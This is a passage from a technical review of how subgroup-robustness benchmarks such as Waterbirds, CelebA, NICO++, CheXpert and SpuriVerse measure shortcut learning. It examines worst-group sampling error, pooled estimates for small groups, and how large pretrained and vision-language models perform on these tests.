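We can observe only the loss on each individual, not $\mu(Z)$, so Li and colleagues train a second model to predict the loss from $Z$, then correct for that model's errors. They applied this method to 4,788 patients on warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies up to tenfold between people. Linear regression predicted the dose about as well as three other models, even for the worst 5% of patients. But for every model, the loss on those patients was as much as six times the average.

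They also tested whether they could use the measure to choose a model for future data, using FMoW's satellite images. Four networks had accuracies between 59% and 61% on images from before 2013. DenseNet IRM did best on average loss, while a network based on CLIP, which OpenAI had pretrained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, did best on the worst-case measure. On images from 2016 onwards, the CLIP network was the most accurate of the four, at 56% overall and 38% in Africa, compared with 51% and 31% for DenseNet IRM.

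This is a real success, but it is one choice among four models, and CLIP already had a reputation for robustness. The measure also covers only new mixtures of existing data, so it could not have predicted how far accuracy would fall in Africa. Above all, although users no longer have to define the groups, they must still record the relevant attribute in $Z$. If $Z$ contains age and sex but not drains, the expected loss averages over patients with and without drains, which hides the model's use of the shortcut.

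### Predicting accuracy from unlabelled data

A hospital may have its own X-rays but no diagnoses or group labels for them. Several methods estimate a model's accuracy from such unlabelled data. One sets a confidence threshold on labelled validation data, then takes the share of new images above the threshold as the predicted accuracy. Another bases its estimate on how often different models agree.

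In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 10 such methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they ranked the models by predicted performance and by true accuracy, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The table shows this correlation averaged over the methods.

| Dataset | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (artificially corrupted images) | 0.746 |
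| NICO++ | 0.705 |
| FMoW | 0.435 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.185 |
| CivilComments | 0.115 |
| Waterbirds | 0.059 |
| CelebA | 0.042 |
| CheXpert | −0.248 |

The three subpopulation datasets have the worst results of all 29 datasets. Yu and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. A model that has learned to associate blond hair with women will label a blond man "not blond" with high confidence, so a method that relies on confidence counts the mistake as a correct prediction.

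The design of these tests probably adds to the problem. The new data consisted only of waterbirds on land for Waterbirds and only of blond men for CelebA, so every example in each test had the same class. One method, COT, compares the mix of predicted classes with the mix in the validation data. A perfect model would call every bird a waterbird, and because that mix is very different from the validation data's, COT would predict that the model does badly. Its correlation was −0.960 on Waterbirds and −0.922 on CelebA. A hospital's new X-rays would come from both ill and healthy patients, so COT might do better there.

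This cannot be the whole explanation. Yu and colleagues also tested five methods that do not need a mix of classes. On single classes from PACS, where there was no strong spurious correlation, the average correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79, but the same five methods average only about 0.29 on Waterbirds, 0.28 on CelebA and −0.50 on CheXpert. The method that compares average confidence on new and old data had a correlation of 0.825 on Waterbirds but −0.752 on CheXpert, so someone who trusted it because of its Waterbirds result would have tended to pick the worse X-ray models.

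### Attributes labelled by AI

Labelling attributes by hand is expensive. Lin and colleagues needed more than 12.6 million individual annotations for their face dataset. They also had four older AI models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, label 2,000 of the images. They treated the human labels as correct, so every disagreement counted as an error by the AI model, even on attributes such as race and gender, which the annotators judged by appearance.

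Chest drains are a harder test, because many X-ray archives have no drain labels and a missed drain can put a patient in the wrong group. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) trained a network to find drains in CheXpert. The network had an AUROC of 0.84 on 60 test images, so the researchers kept only its most confident predictions. This should remove many errors, but it also removes X-rays where drains are hard to see.

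In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), an AI coding agent designed a drain detector that found every drain in its test set and classified 97.1% of the images correctly. The researchers then used it to label the NIH archive and X-rays from other sources, and warned that some of those labels might be wrong.

The warning is justified because the drain labels used to train and test this detector come from NEATX, a set of annotations by non-experts. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) reports that NEATX covers only patients with a collapsed lung. The 97.1% therefore does not measure how well the detector works on patients without a collapsed lung, and the shortcut misleads when one of those patients has a drain.

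Pedersen and colleagues used drain labels from another network trained on NEATX. They looked at five X-rays of patients without a collapsed lung, and three that the network had labelled "no drain" did contain one, small and near the edge of the image. Five images are too few to estimate an error rate. Overall, though, the network's drain count looks too high. It found drains in 46% of the test images without a collapsed lung, compared with 23% for men and 15% for women in the CheXpert sample that Olesen and colleagues used. The archives differ, but probably not enough to explain that gap.

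Errors like these also make it hard to tell whether a model uses the shortcut. Pedersen and colleagues found that MedCLIP, a network pretrained on X-rays and medical reports, had an AUROC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. In earlier work they cite, another network scored 0.940 and 0.770 on the same archive. MedCLIP may rely less on drains than the other network, or the wrong labels may have mixed the two groups and hidden part of the difference.

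## Are the groups large and varied enough to measure?

The groups are often too small. Several benchmarks base their worst-group score on fewer than 200 test images, and NICO++ uses fewer than 50. Waterbirds has enough images to show that DFR beats ERM by 20 points, but no benchmark discussed here has enough to rank methods that differ by a point. Many groups are also so broad that differences within them can go unnoticed, even when they are larger than the differences between groups.

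### The sampling error of one group

Suppose a classifier is right about a fraction $p$ of all blond men, and researchers test it on $n$ of them. If the photographs are independent, the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution with variance $np(1-p)$. Accuracy is that number divided by $n$, so its standard error (its typical distance from $p$) is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

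About 95% of test sets would give an accuracy within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy, $p$. CelebA's validation set has 182 blond men, so if the true accuracy on that group is 90%, the standard error is 2.2 points and the 95% margin is 4.4 points either way.

| Smallest or deciding group | Images | Margin at 85% | Margin at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, blond men, validation | 182 | ±5.2 | ±4.4 |
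| CelebA, blond men, test | 180 | ±5.2 | ±4.4 |
| Waterbirds, waterbirds on land, validation | 133 | ±6.1 | ±5.1 |
| Waterbirds, waterbirds on land, test | 642 | ±2.8 | ±2.3 |
| MIMIC-CXR, test | about 920 | ±2.3 | ±1.9 |
| CheXpert, test | about 100 | ±7.0 | ±5.9 |
| MetaShift, test | probably 65 | ±8.7 | ±7.3 |
| NICO++, average test group | 49 | ±10.0 | ±8.4 |

The X-ray counts are estimates. Yang and colleagues split both archives at random, so the smallest training group should make up about the same share of the test set.

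The MetaShift count of 65 is inferred from the published scores. Methods that got the same result in all three training runs scored 81.5%, 83.1% or 84.6%. These scores equal 53, 54 and 55 correct answers out of 65, and no smaller group could produce all three.

The margins of error for CelebA are probably too narrow, because many celebrities appear in it more than once, and a network that misclassifies one photograph of a person is more likely to misclassify another.

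### Gaps of two or three photographs

Many published rankings depend on gaps smaller than these margins. With attribute labels, the four best methods on CelebA in SubpopBench score between 89.0% and 90.4%. If blond men are the worst group for all four, first and fourth place differ by two or three photographs. On MetaShift without labels, the best method beats ERM by three points, or two images. On Waterbirds with the original labels, Jo and colleagues' method beat Group DRO by 0.2 points, or about one of the 642 photographs.

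Training each method several times does not solve this. The "±" after a score usually describes variation between training runs, and every run is scored on the same 180 photos of blond men, so a method that happens to suit those photos will score well each time.

Comparing two methods on the same photographs is more precise than the margins suggest, because both tend to fail on the same difficult ones. Only the photographs on which they disagree matter. If method A alone is right on $b$ of them and method B alone on $c$, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is

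$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose methods A and B disagree on ten of the 180 photographs of blond men, and A is right on seven of those. A leads by four photographs, or 2.2 points, with a margin of error of 3.4 points, so its lead could still be luck. Testing the methods on two separate sets of that size would give a margin of about 6.2 points, so a paired test, which uses the same photographs for both, is clearly more precise. But it requires each method's answer to each photograph, which a table of accuracies does not provide.

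### Why the minimum is too low

Worst-group accuracy has a second problem, which is that taking the minimum favours groups that had bad luck. If $\hat{A}_g$ is the measured accuracy on group $g$ and $A_g$ the true accuracy, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_g \hat{A}_g\big] \le \min_g A_g$$

Even a classifier that is equally accurate on every group will usually have a measured worst group below its true accuracy. The size of the bias depends on how many groups there are and how many images each one has:

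| Groups | Test images in each | True accuracy in every group | Expected worst-group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 180 | 90% | 87.7% |
| 4 | 48 | 85% | 79.6% |
| 360 | 48 | 85% | 68.3% |

The last row has the dimensions of NICO++. A classifier equally accurate on every group would lose almost 17 points there by chance. A score of 68% on NICO++ could therefore reflect a fairer classifier than a score of 80% on a benchmark with four groups.

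The downward bias in worst-group accuracy is largest when the groups are equally accurate. On Waterbirds, ERM usually has one group far below the rest, so that group almost always scores lowest and the measured worst-group accuracy is nearly unbiased. If a better method brings all four groups to 90%, any of them can score lowest by chance, and the expected worst-group accuracy is about a point below 90%. The metric therefore slightly understates the gains of the best methods.

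### The tiny groups that decide NICO++

Most of the actual scores on NICO++ lie between 25% and 43%, and chance cannot explain these scores. Some groups really are much harder than others, but the groups that determine the score are also very small.

Yang and colleagues set aside 50 test images for each combination of object and context, but some combinations have too few photographs, so the test set has 17,483 images instead of 18,000. In the results without attribute labels, reweighting scored exactly 25.0% in all three runs, and CRT and a variant of it scored exactly 33.3%. A group of 50 images cannot produce either score, because neither a quarter nor a third of 50 is a whole number.

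With attribute labels, four other methods scored exactly 40.0% every time. A single group could produce scores of 25.0%, 33.3% and 40.0% only if its size were divisible by four, three and five. The smallest such size is 60, which is larger than any of the groups. These scores must therefore come from at least two different groups, so they don't all measure performance on the same examples.

The published figures are consistent with several group sizes. A group of 12, 24, 36 or 48 images could produce both 25.0% and 33.3%, as could two separate groups, one of four images and one of three. If the group has 12 images, the two scores differ by one correct answer, and the exact 95% confidence interval for three out of 12 runs from 5% to 57%. Bell and colleagues' scores on NICO++ fit a worst group of 15 images, which suggests a similar size.

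At most 13 of the 360 groups can have 12 or fewer test images, because each group that small accounts for at least 38 of the 517 missing images. These groups are also among the combinations that Yang and colleagues left out of training. NICO++ is therefore least precise where attribute generalisation is hardest. Its scores are weak evidence either that methods have made no progress on that problem or that a new method has solved it.

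### Differences inside a broad group

SubpopBench's X-ray data put everyone who is neither White nor Black into one category, "Other". A group this large gives a precise average, but the average can hide poor results for a smaller community within the group, just as overall accuracy can hide poor results for the worst group.

According to Alloula and colleagues, Movva and colleagues (2023) found that the performance of clinical risk models often varied more within four commonly used ethnic groups than between them. A benchmark with those four groups could show a small gap between them even if some patients got much worse predictions than others in the same group.

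Groups that nobody has named can differ even more. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) searched for such groups in the results of a model that detects enlarged hearts, and found larger gaps than between groups defined by recorded information. Across 15 discovered groups, the share of enlarged hearts that the model caught ranged from 10% to 98%. In one group, it caught 98.4% but correctly cleared only 1.7% of the patients without the condition, so it flagged almost everybody. Some of this contrast is expected because a search can pick out extreme groups by chance, but in seven of the 15 groups the detection rate differed significantly from that of the remaining patients.

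Dividing broad groups more finely soon leaves too few people in each to measure a model's performance precisely. *Robust inference for risk heterogeneity under group imbalance* (2026) uses eICU, a large public database of intensive-care patients, in which the category "Asian" has 522 records and 49 deaths. If a model correctly predicted 85% of those deaths, the margin of error would be ten percentage points either way. Separating Chinese patients from Indian ones would make it wider still.

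*Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (2022) split Asian and Pacific Islander people into more than ten groups, including Hmong, Cambodian and Asian Indian. It kept only groups with at least 300 people, including at least 30 with each label, which excluded smaller communities. Even in the remaining groups, a detection rate of 85% measured on the minimum of 30 people would have a margin of error of 13 percentage points.

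### How quickly intersections run out

Each extra yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups, so $N$ attributes, counting the class label as one, define $2^N$ groups (*Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*). CelebA has 40 such attributes. Using ten of them would create 1,024 groups, with an average of fewer than 20 test photographs each, and the rarest would be empty.

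*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) shows the same problem in hospital data. Its sample of 5,000 patients with diabetes included 2,689 women. Of those women, 620 were over 80, and only six of the 620 were Hispanic. Dividing the patients by race, age and gender produced 32 groups. Eight had fewer than ten patients, and nearly half had fewer than 25.

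Some measures need even more data because they use only some of the patients in a group. For example, the rate at which a model misses patients who later return to hospital depends only on the patients who do return. If none of the six women returned, the rate is undefined for them.

Researchers usually leave small groups out or merge them into a category like "other". *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (2023), which evaluates a model of COVID-19 risk, had unusually detailed data, with eight answers for race and 48 for ethnicity. But the sample was still too small to combine race with Hispanic ethnicity, and the paper excluded patients who had marked two or more races.

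These omissions can make a benchmark look easier, because a worst-group score is the lowest accuracy among the groups tested. People with the rarest combinations cannot lower the score if the test set has no examples of them.

### Intervals and pooling

Confidence intervals are the easiest remedy because they need no new data. But they must be wider for a benchmark with many groups, since about 18 of 360 intervals at the 95% level would miss the true value by chance. A simple correction divides the permitted 5% error among the groups, which widens the margin from 1.96 standard errors to 2.5 for four groups and 3.8 for 360. For a NICO++ group of 48 images, the 3.8 margin is about 20 points either way, which accurately reflects the uncertainty but is of little use for choosing a method.

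Pooling tries to get more from the same data by letting similar groups inform each other. In its simplest form, it moves each group's measured accuracy $Z_a$ towards the overall average $\bar{\mu}$:

$$\hat{\mu}_a = \bar{\mu} + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma_a^2}\,(Z_a - \bar{\mu})$$

Here $\sigma_a$ is the standard error for the group and $\tau$ is how much true accuracy varies between groups. Suppose average accuracy is 85%, $\tau$ is five points, and a group scores 60%. If the group has ten patients, the standard error is about 11 points and the estimate is 81%; with 500 patients, they are 1.6 points and 62%.

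Herlihy and colleagues refine this by pooling most strongly across groups that share an attribute. They fit a regression that predicts each group's performance from its race, age and gender, from medical factors such as earlier hospital visits, and from a separate term for the exact combination:

$$\min_{\theta_0,\,\theta} \; \sum_a \frac{1}{\sigma_a^2}\big(\theta_0 + \theta \cdot \phi^a - Z_a\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert_1$$

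The list $\phi^a$ describes group $a$, and $\theta$ contains a weight for each item on the list. Groups with small standard errors count for more in the fit. The penalty $\lambda$ pushes a weight to zero unless the data support it. If $\lambda$ is zero, the method returns each group's own score, and if $\lambda$ is very large, every group gets the same average. For values in between, the estimate for the six Hispanic women over 80 also uses data from other women, other Hispanic patients and other people over 80.

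To test the method, Herlihy and colleagues treated 73,988 hospital admissions as the whole population and drew 20 samples of 5,000. The regression was much more accurate than scoring each group separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Two older pooling methods that use only the scores and their standard errors did about as well, so most of the benefit seems to come from pooling itself. The regression has the advantage of also providing confidence intervals, which were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and contained the true value about as often as they should.

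Even so, the intervals for the rate of missed readmissions stayed wide, and a statistical test detected no difference between groups. Herlihy and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence of equal performance, because the samples were too small to tell.

*SureMap* (2024) extends pooling to several organisations that evaluate a model on their own users. Combining their data improved its estimates in every setting tested, and even one other organisation's data helped. A hospital with few patients from some group could therefore use another hospital's results to improve its estimates for that group, if the model behaves similarly in both hospitals.

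Pooling introduces bias because it treats a surprising score in a small group as probably noise, while a worst-group test is meant to find the group that really is an exception. If a model failed the six Hispanic women for a reason that affected nobody else, pooling would pull their score towards that of patients the model served well. Pooled estimates are best for describing typical performance across many small groups, and a suspiciously low raw score is still a reason to look for more patients in that group.

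### Collecting or generating more examples

The formula for the standard error also gives the number of examples needed for a chosen margin $m$:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

Measuring a group's accuracy to within two percentage points takes 864 examples if the accuracy is 90%, and halving that margin of error takes four times as many. CelebA's test set has 180 blond men among 19,962 portraits. At that rate, a random sample would need about 96,000 portraits to include 864 blond men. Searching for blond men directly would take only 684 more portraits, but someone would have to find and label them. For a rare disease in a small community, there may not be enough patients to reach the required number.

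Group sizes can be more flexible in training data than in test data. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* calculates which groups to enlarge from how easily a network's features separate the classes and attributes. The best change in group sizes often differs from evening them out, so this method may make better use of a limited budget. A test set still needs enough examples of each group to score that group precisely.

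Generating images is a cheaper way to fill rare groups. *SAGE* sorts the training images of each class into clusters, then generates as many new images as there are real ones, favouring the rarer clusters. It beat the best earlier methods that use no group labels by up to 7.7 points in worst-group accuracy. The clusters match the real groups more closely on some datasets than on others, with a purity of 98.2% on CelebA and 72.5% on MetaShift. The extra training images don't make the score more precise, because the test photographs are unchanged.

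*Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) generates synthetic test data. On Adult, a table of census records, its estimates for intersectional groups were closer to the reference values than estimates from the real test set alone. Many of these groups had no score from the real test set, because the researchers required at least 100 records to report one. Synthetic records can make up the numbers, but a generator trained on only a few people from a group has little basis for reproducing how other members of that group vary.

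## Do these benchmarks still work for large pretrained models?

These benchmarks still work for pretrained models that researchers then train on the benchmark's own data, although the best methods now score too close together on Waterbirds to rank. They work much less well for models that answer questions about images without such training. Those models were never trained on the artificial link between birds and backgrounds in the Waterbirds training set, so their errors may not come from that shortcut. Two newer benchmarks, SpurLens and SpuriVerse, test for shortcuts that models learned in pretraining, their earlier training on large, general datasets.

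### Models that never saw the training set

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in words. Researchers often test these models "zero-shot", meaning without training them on the task. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) argue in *SpurLens* that Waterbirds is a poor zero-shot test because its pictures look artificial. A model may fail on them because they are unlike anything it has seen, whatever the background.

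They ran the test on three open models anyway. In the prompt, they listed the kinds of seabird and waterfowl that count as waterbirds, then asked whether the image contained a waterbird. The table shows accuracy in each group.

| Model | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Landbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 94.6% | 81.4% | 64.0% | 96.0% |
| LLaVA | 59.3% | 13.2% | 77.4% | 99.8% |
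| Llama | 94.3% | 79.9% | 39.0% | 70.9% |

Hosseini and colleagues interpret the gaps as real spurious correlations, despite their own warning, and the figures partly support this interpretation. Every picture in Waterbirds is a composite, even when the bird and background match, so clumsy pasting alone cannot explain why the mismatched pictures are harder. In all three models, a water background made "yes" answers more common, by 13 to 46 points for waterbirds and 22 to 32 points for landbirds.

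A mallard in a bamboo forest is a more unusual picture than a mallard on a lake, and accuracy doesn't show whether a model fails because the scene is unusual or because it relies on the background. Some scenes also contain extra birds, so "yes" can be the correct answer to a landbird picture and still count as an error.

Worst-group accuracy also measures something different here, because which group is worst depends partly on how readily each model answers "yes". Classifiers trained on Waterbirds usually do worst on waterbirds on land, but Qwen and Llama did worst on landbirds on water. Llama answered "yes" for 29% of landbirds even on land, while LLaVA answered "yes" for only 59% of waterbirds on water.

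The same thing happened on CelebA. Qwen2-VL correctly classified 96.6% of blond men, the group on which trained classifiers fail, and did worst on non-blond women, at 74.8%. Hosseini and colleagues found that when the model's answer differed from the label, the hair colour was often ambiguous to people too.

Blanking out the background would help distinguish the two explanations. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) did this on 1,000 test images with a model trained on Waterbirds. Accuracy rose by about seven points in each of the two mismatched groups and fell by about nine in each of the matched ones, as expected if the model had been using the background as evidence. If odd scenes merely confuse a zero-shot model, removing the background should raise its accuracy on mismatched images without lowering it on matched ones.

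Letting a model skip images it is unsure about can still leave a high error rate in the worst group. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) tested this with two versions of CLIP, a network pretrained on images and captions, without changing their weights. When OpenAI's version answered about 90% of Waterbirds images, it was wrong on 12.6% of those overall and 30.6% in the worst group. When it answered only the 70% it was surest of, the overall error fell to 6.9%, but the worst group's error was still 24.0%.

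### What more pretraining changes

When researchers do train a network on the benchmark, its pretraining matters a lot. In SubpopBench, Yang and colleagues compared networks pretrained on ImageNet-1K (1.2 million labelled photographs), ImageNet-21K (14 million) and SWAG (3.6 billion Instagram pictures with their hashtags). The table shows worst-group accuracy without attribute labels for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The last two rows are for CLIP networks.

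| Pretraining data | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, DFR | NICO++, ERM | CheXpert, ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 49.4% | 81.2% | 33.3% | 40.4% |
| ImageNet-21K | 69.9% | 88.9% | 50.0% | 47.5% |
| SWAG | 82.7% | 88.6% | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| LAION-2B (2.3 billion captioned images) | 45.2% | 78.4% | 30.0% | 49.2% |
| OpenAI's 400 million captioned images | 26.5% | 77.4% | 33.3% | 42.2% |

Switching from ImageNet-1K to SWAG pretraining raised ERM's accuracy on Waterbirds by 33 points, a larger gain than most robustness methods achieve. It also cut DFR's lead over ERM from 32 points to six. How much a method appears to help on Waterbirds therefore depends heavily on the pretrained network it is used with.

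A large pretraining set is not enough, though. The CLIP networks were pretrained on hundreds of millions or billions of images and still did worse with ERM than the ImageNet-1K network. Pretraining on photographs also helped less with X-rays. The SWAG network reached 52.5% on CheXpert, while a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-1K reached 59.2%. The NICO++ figures are too coarse to add much because they depend on a few images.

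*Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) found vision transformers more robust than convolutional networks, an older type that includes ResNet-50. Its best transformer gave the same answer for 93.9% of pairs of Waterbirds images that differed in background. Yang and colleagues later found no general advantage for transformers. ResNets tended to do better on Waterbirds and CheXpert, and transformers on NICO++.

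A more recent paper, *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026), compares five methods of training a new last layer on four pretrained networks that are otherwise kept fixed. One of the networks, DINOv2, learned from images without labels. The table shows the highest worst-group accuracy for each network and the method that achieved it.

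| Network | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.2% (DFR) | 85.1% (DFR) |
| CLIP | 83.8% (DFR) | 90.5% (Group DRO) |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 87.7% (DFR) | 87.4% (Group DRO) |
| DINOv2 | 94.9% (DFR) | 84.6% (Group DRO) |

DINOv2 was the best network on Waterbirds by seven points and the worst on CelebA. DFR was the best method with every network on Waterbirds, but with only one on CelebA. Using Waterbirds to choose either the network or the method would often have led to a bad choice for CelebA, even though CelebA is one of the benchmarks most similar to Waterbirds in design.

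Four networks are too few for a firm conclusion. Octadion and colleagues also excluded 33 of their 200 runs for low accuracy, and their ResNet-50 results are well below published ones because they used a simple training setup. DINOv2's lead over ResNet-50 would probably be smaller with better training.

Strongly pretrained models also rely on shortcuts when classifying natural photographs. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) compares a classifier's learned weights with representations of words to identify words that are close to a class but unrelated to it. The shortcuts it found remained after further training of the whole network and also affected other leading pretrained networks. In the worst case, they reduced accuracy on an ImageNet class by 95%.

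### Does Waterbirds still separate methods?

Waterbirds still separates ERM from methods designed for robustness, but no longer separates the best of those methods from one another. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, report these worst-group accuracies for a ResNet-50:

| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
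|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.8% | 61.3% | 74.9% |
| LISA | 89.2% | 59.8% | 81.9% |
| Group DRO | 91.6% | 67.1% | 76.1% |
| DFR | 92.3% | 72.8% | 87.3% |
| DaC | 92.4% | 78.3% | 84.9% |
| New method | 92.5% | 81.7% | 87.4% |

DaC makes extra training images by recombining parts of existing ones. The new method uses large pretrained models to find the object in each training image and redraw the background, then trains the network to produce similar features for all versions of the same image.

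The last four methods are within 0.9 points of each other on Waterbirds. If waterbirds on land are the worst group, this gap is about six of the group's 642 test photographs. The same methods differ by almost 15 points on MetaShift and 11 on NICO++. Judging by ERM's scores, these appear to be different versions of the datasets from those in SubpopBench. LISA scored 18 points higher than ERM on Waterbirds but slightly lower on MetaShift.

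The four leading methods have also reached about 93%. Because some of the labels are wrong, a classifier that recognised every bird correctly would score no higher than that. A higher score, such as DINOv2's 94.9%, may mean that the classifier has learned some of the labelling errors.

A larger network does not always raise the score. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) retrains the last layer with more weight on examples the first model predicted poorly. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026), AFR scored 88.9% on Waterbirds with a large CLIP network, compared with its published 90.4% with a ResNet-50. The 2026 paper also uses a harder version of Waterbirds in which every training bird is on the matching background, so there are no birds on mismatched backgrounds to give more weight.

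Many new methods are never tested on large networks. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, from 2026, compares its method with 24 others, but still uses a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-1K for images and BERT for text.

Octadion and colleagues found another measure that hardly depends on the training method. They had each classifier return a set of possible labels, with a threshold meant to include the correct label for 90% of images. With ERM on CLIP's features, the sets included the correct label for 89% of all Waterbirds images but only 51% of those in the worst group. Setting a separate threshold for each group raised the worst group's figure to 85% without retraining.

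The training methods differed by up to 36 points on this measure with a shared threshold, but by at most 2.4 with separate thresholds. But separate thresholds also made the sets larger. In the worst group, the average set grew from 1.08 labels to 1.28. Since there are only two classes, a set containing both labels doesn't narrow down the answer.

### FMoW with CLIP

The satellite-image benchmark FMoW still challenges large models because its shift comes from changes in the world. According to *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2025), a medium-sized CLIP network classified only 16.3% of the images correctly zero-shot, and 14.5% in the worst region. The gap between regions is small only because the network does badly in all of them.

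The same paper lists a larger CLIP network that other researchers had trained further on FMoW. It reached 63.3% on average and 46.0% in the worst region, a gap of 17 points. That worst-region score is slightly below the one Crasto and Rolf got with ERM, and almost ten points below the one they got with their own method. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) likewise found that CLIP was weak on FMoW until it was trained on it. Models pretrained on web images evidently still need training on satellite images, and that training brings the regional gap back.

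### SpurLens and natural photographs

SpurLens uses existing photographs instead of composites. For each kind of object, GPT-4 suggests cues that often appear with it, such as roads for fire hydrants. For each cue, an object detector ranks the photographs by how clearly the cue is present. The researchers then ask the model being tested whether the object is present in the 50 or 100 photographs at each end of the ranking, and keep the cue that makes the largest difference to its answers.

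The table shows how often three models recognised objects in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and how often they reported an object that was not there.

| Model | Recognised, with cue | Recognised, without cue | False report, with cue | False report, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 (2026) | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

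Qwen3.5 did better than Qwen2-VL on COCO, but on ImageNet photographs it reported absent objects more often when the cue was present (18.8%, compared with 12.1%). Hosseini and colleagues warn against ranking models by these figures, because each model is tested on the cues that affect it most. Picking the largest of many gaps also exaggerates the typical effect, although they found larger gaps than a random ranking would produce.

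SpurLens uses natural photographs, so it does not hold other features of the image constant, whereas a semi-synthetic dataset can. For example, a hydrant photographed away from a road may also be smaller, darker or partly hidden.

### How SpuriVerse turned 11,225 errors into 124 shortcuts

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started from a model's mistakes instead of a suspected shortcut. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, multiple-choice questions about images from four existing benchmarks and narrowed down its errors:

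| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| All questions | 55,911 |
| GPT-4o answered wrongly | 11,225 |
| GPT-4o blamed a misleading feature | 1,717 |
| Human reviewers agreed | 194 |
| The feature lowered accuracy on generated images | 124 |

For example, a model may answer that the weather is rainy in a sunny scene because somebody is holding an umbrella. To check this, the researchers generated ten sunny scenes with an umbrella and ten without. They kept the question if the umbrella lowered accuracy by at least 30 percentage points for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max. The finished benchmark has 1,364 questions, which cover the 124 original images and, for each, the ten generated images that include the misleading feature.

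They tested 15 models. The table shows a selection, with ordinary questions from the same four benchmarks for comparison.

| Model | Original images | Generated images | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 37.1% | 42.9% | 78.8% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
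| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

No model did better than guessing on the original images. These scores are for models from early 2025 or earlier, so they don't show how models from late 2026 would perform.

The low scores on original images come partly from how the questions were selected. The benchmark includes only questions that GPT-4o had already answered wrongly, 124 in all, so GPT-4o's score of 15.3% mostly reflects answers that changed on a second attempt. On the generated images, it came third of the 15 models. The selection probably lowers other models' scores too, since questions that one model gets wrong tend to be hard for the rest. The ordinary questions were not selected this way, so the gap of 35 to 67 points between the two sets overstates the effect of the misleading features. A fairer comparison would use the generated images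 without the misleading feature, since the question stays the same.

The check with generated images is useful but noisy. A model that was right half the time with or without the feature would show a 30-point drop by chance in about 13% of cases. If three such models erred independently, at least one would show that drop in about a third of cases. Since 64% of the questions passed, chance cannot explain most of them, but some of the 124 shortcuts may not be real. Others fit the definition of a shortcut only loosely. One published example, mistaking a mannequin for a person, looks more like an ordinary recognition error.

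About 91% of the images are synthetic, which raises the same worry as the composites in Waterbirds. Being synthetic does not seem to have made them harder, since most models did better on them than on the originals. But the benchmark has only 124 situations, and multiple pictures of the same situation are not independent tests. A score of 38% on the originals has a margin of error of about 8.5 points, which is too large to rank the leading models.

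### What the fine-tuning result means

Yang, Lee and colleagues also trained two open models on most of the shortcuts and tested them on the rest. These are the accuracies for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over five divisions of the data:

| Further training on | Held-out original images | Held-out generated images | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.2% | 41.9% | 81.2% |
| Original images | 45.6% | 45.1% | 81.4% |
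| Generated images | 78.4% | 75.6% | 67.2% |
| Generated images and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 64.6% | 74.5% |

The large rise from 35.2% to 78.4% came on shortcuts that the model had not trained on. Yang, Lee and colleagues conclude that models can learn a general ability to ignore misleading features. They attribute the 14-point loss on ordinary questions to the model no longer using shortcuts that had helped on them.

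A simpler explanation fits both results. The obvious answer was wrong in every training example, so a model could learn to avoid whichever answer looks most obvious. That would raise its score on SpuriVerse and lower it on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Training on pairs of images with and without the misleading feature would be a better test, because avoiding the obvious answer would fail on half of the images.

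Prompting alone produced part of the gain. When GPT-4o was told to describe potentially misleading features and then answer without using them, its accuracy on the original images rose from 16.1% to 41.9%, while its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by only two points. Similar warnings did not close the gaps in SpurLens.

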